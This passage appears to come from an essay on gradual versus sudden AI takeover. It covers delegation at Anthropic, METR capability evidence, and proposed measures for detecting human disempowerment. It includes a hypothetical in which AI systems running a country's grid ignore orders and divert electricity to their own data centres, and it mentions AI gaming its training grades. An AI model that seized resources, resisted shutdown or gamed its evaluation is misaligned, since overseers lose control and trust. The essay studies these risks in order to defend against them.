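Jones's argument still holds after the correction. The computer gained 750 points between 1985 and 2000, and another 750 between 2000 and 2015. The first gain lowered the grandmaster's expected score by about 10 percentage points, and the second by 79. Anyone judging computers by their results against grandmasters would have seen little progress in the first 15 years.

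His third example was the fastest. In 2024, Jones and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 technical questions a month from new employees. That December, Anthropic's model Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, Jones was getting 80 percent fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at a thousandth of the cost. If his colleagues saw the same drop, Claude had taken over about 3,200 of the staff's monthly questions, and nearly 27,000 were additional. Some of the extra questions may have come from a growing staff, but people probably also ask more when asking is quick and doesn't bother anyone.

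In all three cases, machines overtook horses or people at a task but did not take control. Chess computers have no power over grandmasters, and Anthropic's staff could have gone back to asking one another questions. An abrupt change is therefore not necessarily a takeover. But it makes a gradual loss of control harder to manage, because the people affected may have little time between the first clear sign of change and when nearly everyone has switched.

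Control could pass from people to AI suddenly even if AI improves steadily. A company has reason to keep people in charge as long as they make slightly better decisions than AI. Once AI makes slightly better decisions, every competing company has reason to switch at about the same time.

### How slow dependence makes a takeover easier

The kinds of loss can combine. Suppose a country puts AI in charge of its power grid, ports and army supplies, and all three work better than before. The engineers who could run the grid by hand retire or find other jobs, so their number falls by 15 percent a year. If running the grid by hand takes at least half the original number, the country loses that ability during the fifth year, and nobody notices because the AI is working well.

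In the tenth year the country suffers a serious cyberattack. The AI systems stop following some of their orders and start directing electricity to the data centres they run on. Officials try to switch the systems off, but only a fifth of the engineers are left.

The three systems are more likely to go wrong together if they are copies of the same model. If each went wrong in one crisis in 20, independently of the others, all three would go wrong together in only one crisis in 8,000. If they shared a flaw that the same conditions triggered, the figure would be one in 20. The country could then lose its grid, ports and army supplies at once, even if the systems had never communicated.

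| Question | Ten years of delegation | The week of the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does it happen? | Slowly | Within days |
| Do AI systems seek power? | Not visibly | Yes |
| Do AI systems act together? | No, each does its own job | Yes, by agreement or because they share a flaw |
| Could people reverse it? | Until the fifth year | No |
| Who holds power at the end? | Officials, at least formally | AI |

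The takeover came suddenly in the final week, but the country had lost its best chance of resisting it five years earlier, through ordinary retirements. Officials watching only for rebellious AI would have seen nothing wrong in the fifth year. Counting engineers would have shown them that the country was vulnerable, but not that the AI had goals of its own.

With a few changes, the story would end differently. If the systems were secretly loyal to the head of the company that built them, the crisis would be a human group seizing power. If they had no goals and failed one after another, it would be closer to the collapse Kasirzadeh describes. In each case, slowly growing dependence does the same damage by removing the people who could have kept things running.

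Humans could also lose control without a cyberattack. *What failure looks like* describes a case in which military leaders issue an order one day and find that the automated forces don't carry it out. The leaders panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same systems. They may have lost control years earlier without knowing it, because they had never before given an order that the systems would not have carried out.

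The country could have protected itself by paying half its engineers to stay and practise. Christiano warned that reducing dependence on machines might be very expensive, and the engineers' pay would seem pointless in every year without a crisis. A rival that let its engineers go would have more money for other things. The same competitive pressure drives the second stage of the horse argument.

Slow dependence also has the advantage of giving people longer to learn how AI goes wrong. *What failure looks like* assumes that society already uses AI fairly widely. Christiano noted that this becomes less likely the faster AI improves. With fast enough progress, the same problems would arise inside a single AI laboratory, and he would expect something closer to the stereotype of a sudden takeover.

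### Evidence on pace and delegation in 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how fast they are improving. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

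The trend seems more reliable than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, an error of that size would shift the date when AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

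It is less clear how well the results carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons in real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would put them about 18 months behind. But Naam found that OpenAI's horizon was growing much more slowly than the extrapolation, so the delay would increase.

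AI is also weaker at work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Long time horizons on software tasks are therefore good evidence that companies can delegate a lot of software work, but weaker evidence that AI is ready to replace directors or ministers.

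Time horizons measure ability, so they are relevant to all three kinds of loss. More capable AI gives people more reason to delegate, and it would be more dangerous if it sought power or served a would-be dictator. But a time horizon doesn't measure whether an AI seeks power, or whether people could still take a job back from it.

Anthropic has measured delegation more directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The figure is evidence of the early steps of a gradual handover at a company that understands AI unusually well. It does not show that Anthropic has lost control of the work, since its staff could presumably still overrule Claude or do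 the research more slowly themselves.

AI research is also an unusually risky job to delegate because, unlike an AI that ran a port, an AI that led this research could influence the next AI's goals. If Claude or a successor had hidden goals, delegating the research to it could also make a sudden takeover easier.

AI may already be speeding up AI progress. METR examined this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary of the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full *recursive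 self-improvement*, in which AI improves itself without human help, less than a year away.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret what they had seen.

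In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers it much more likely than before that AI will soon be able to do all AI research itself. METR's report made him only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, even without more computing power.

AI progress can keep accelerating only if better AI supplies much more research labour, that labour is useful even when computing power for experiments is limited, and the research produces better AI. Davidson thinks recent experience strongly supports the first condition. Progress has already doubled in speed without a shortage of computing power, which rules out the strongest claims about such a bottleneck, but one could still appear later. If none does, AI might become powerful enough for a sudden takeover long before most of the economy depends on it.

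At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...* (November 2026). His warning is mainly about a sudden takeover, since three years leaves little time for a gradual one. But his reason is close to the one he gave in 2019. Training rewards AI for high scores rather than for helping people, and AI is learning to game the grading.

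His forecast is only an expert's judgement, but it fits his earlier view that fast progress would make failure look more like the sudden kind. If he is right, AI could take over while most people still have jobs, when the slow loss of economic value that horses suffered has hardly begun for people.

### How to detect a gradual loss

The tests that AI companies usually run are a poor way to detect gradual disempowerment. Chin notes that leading companies typically test for abilities that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or a sudden loss of control. These tests examine one model at a time, so every model could pass while companies and governments handed over more and more decisions to AI.

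Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring human influence across society. The table lists some of their measures and one way each could mislead.

| Measure | Possible sign of a loss | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | A lasting fall | People may keep their influence as owners or voters |
| Share of major company decisions that AI makes | A rise | People may formally make decisions by approving whatever AI proposes |
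| Money that AI spends without supervision | A rise | The owners may still be able to stop the spending at any time |
| Share of popular books, videos and news that people make | A fall | Audiences may prefer AI's work and remain free to change their minds |
| Complexity of new laws | More laws that few people can understand | Laws were often hard to understand before AI |

They also want to know how influence in one part of society turns into influence in another, for instance how much of the lobbying of governments is done by AI. A fall in labour's share of income would be more worrying if the companies that gained used AI to rewrite the rules on who may own it.

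They admit that nobody has an outside standard for how well an economy or a state serves people, so it is hard to say what level of these measures would be healthy. They also don't know at what point the loss of control becomes critical. Some thresholds might pass unnoticed, as the loss of the fifth-year engineers did, so the direction of these measures over several years is probably more useful than their level in any one year.

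In one example from Christiano's whimper scenario, the hard goal of increasing someone's effective control over resources is replaced by the easy goal of increasing their wealth on paper. A country could report that people owned 99 percent of its wealth even if none of them could change how AI managed it. Governments might also want good figures more than real influence, and AI could help them produce the figures. Anthropic already depends on AI to estimate how much research Claude leads.

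Disagreements between people and AI offer a measure of human control that is harder to fake. Officials could record how often they overrule AI and whether the institution then carries out their decision. A low rate of overruling could mean that the AI gives excellent advice or that nobody dares to question it, so officials would sometimes need to reject good advice on purpose and see whether their decision is carried out.

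Governments could also test directly whether they can still manage without AI. Hospitals already practise running on backup generators, although the mains supply rarely fails. The invented country could have practised running its power grid by hand every year. The drill would have failed at the end of the fifth year, leaving five years to train new engineers before the cyberattack.
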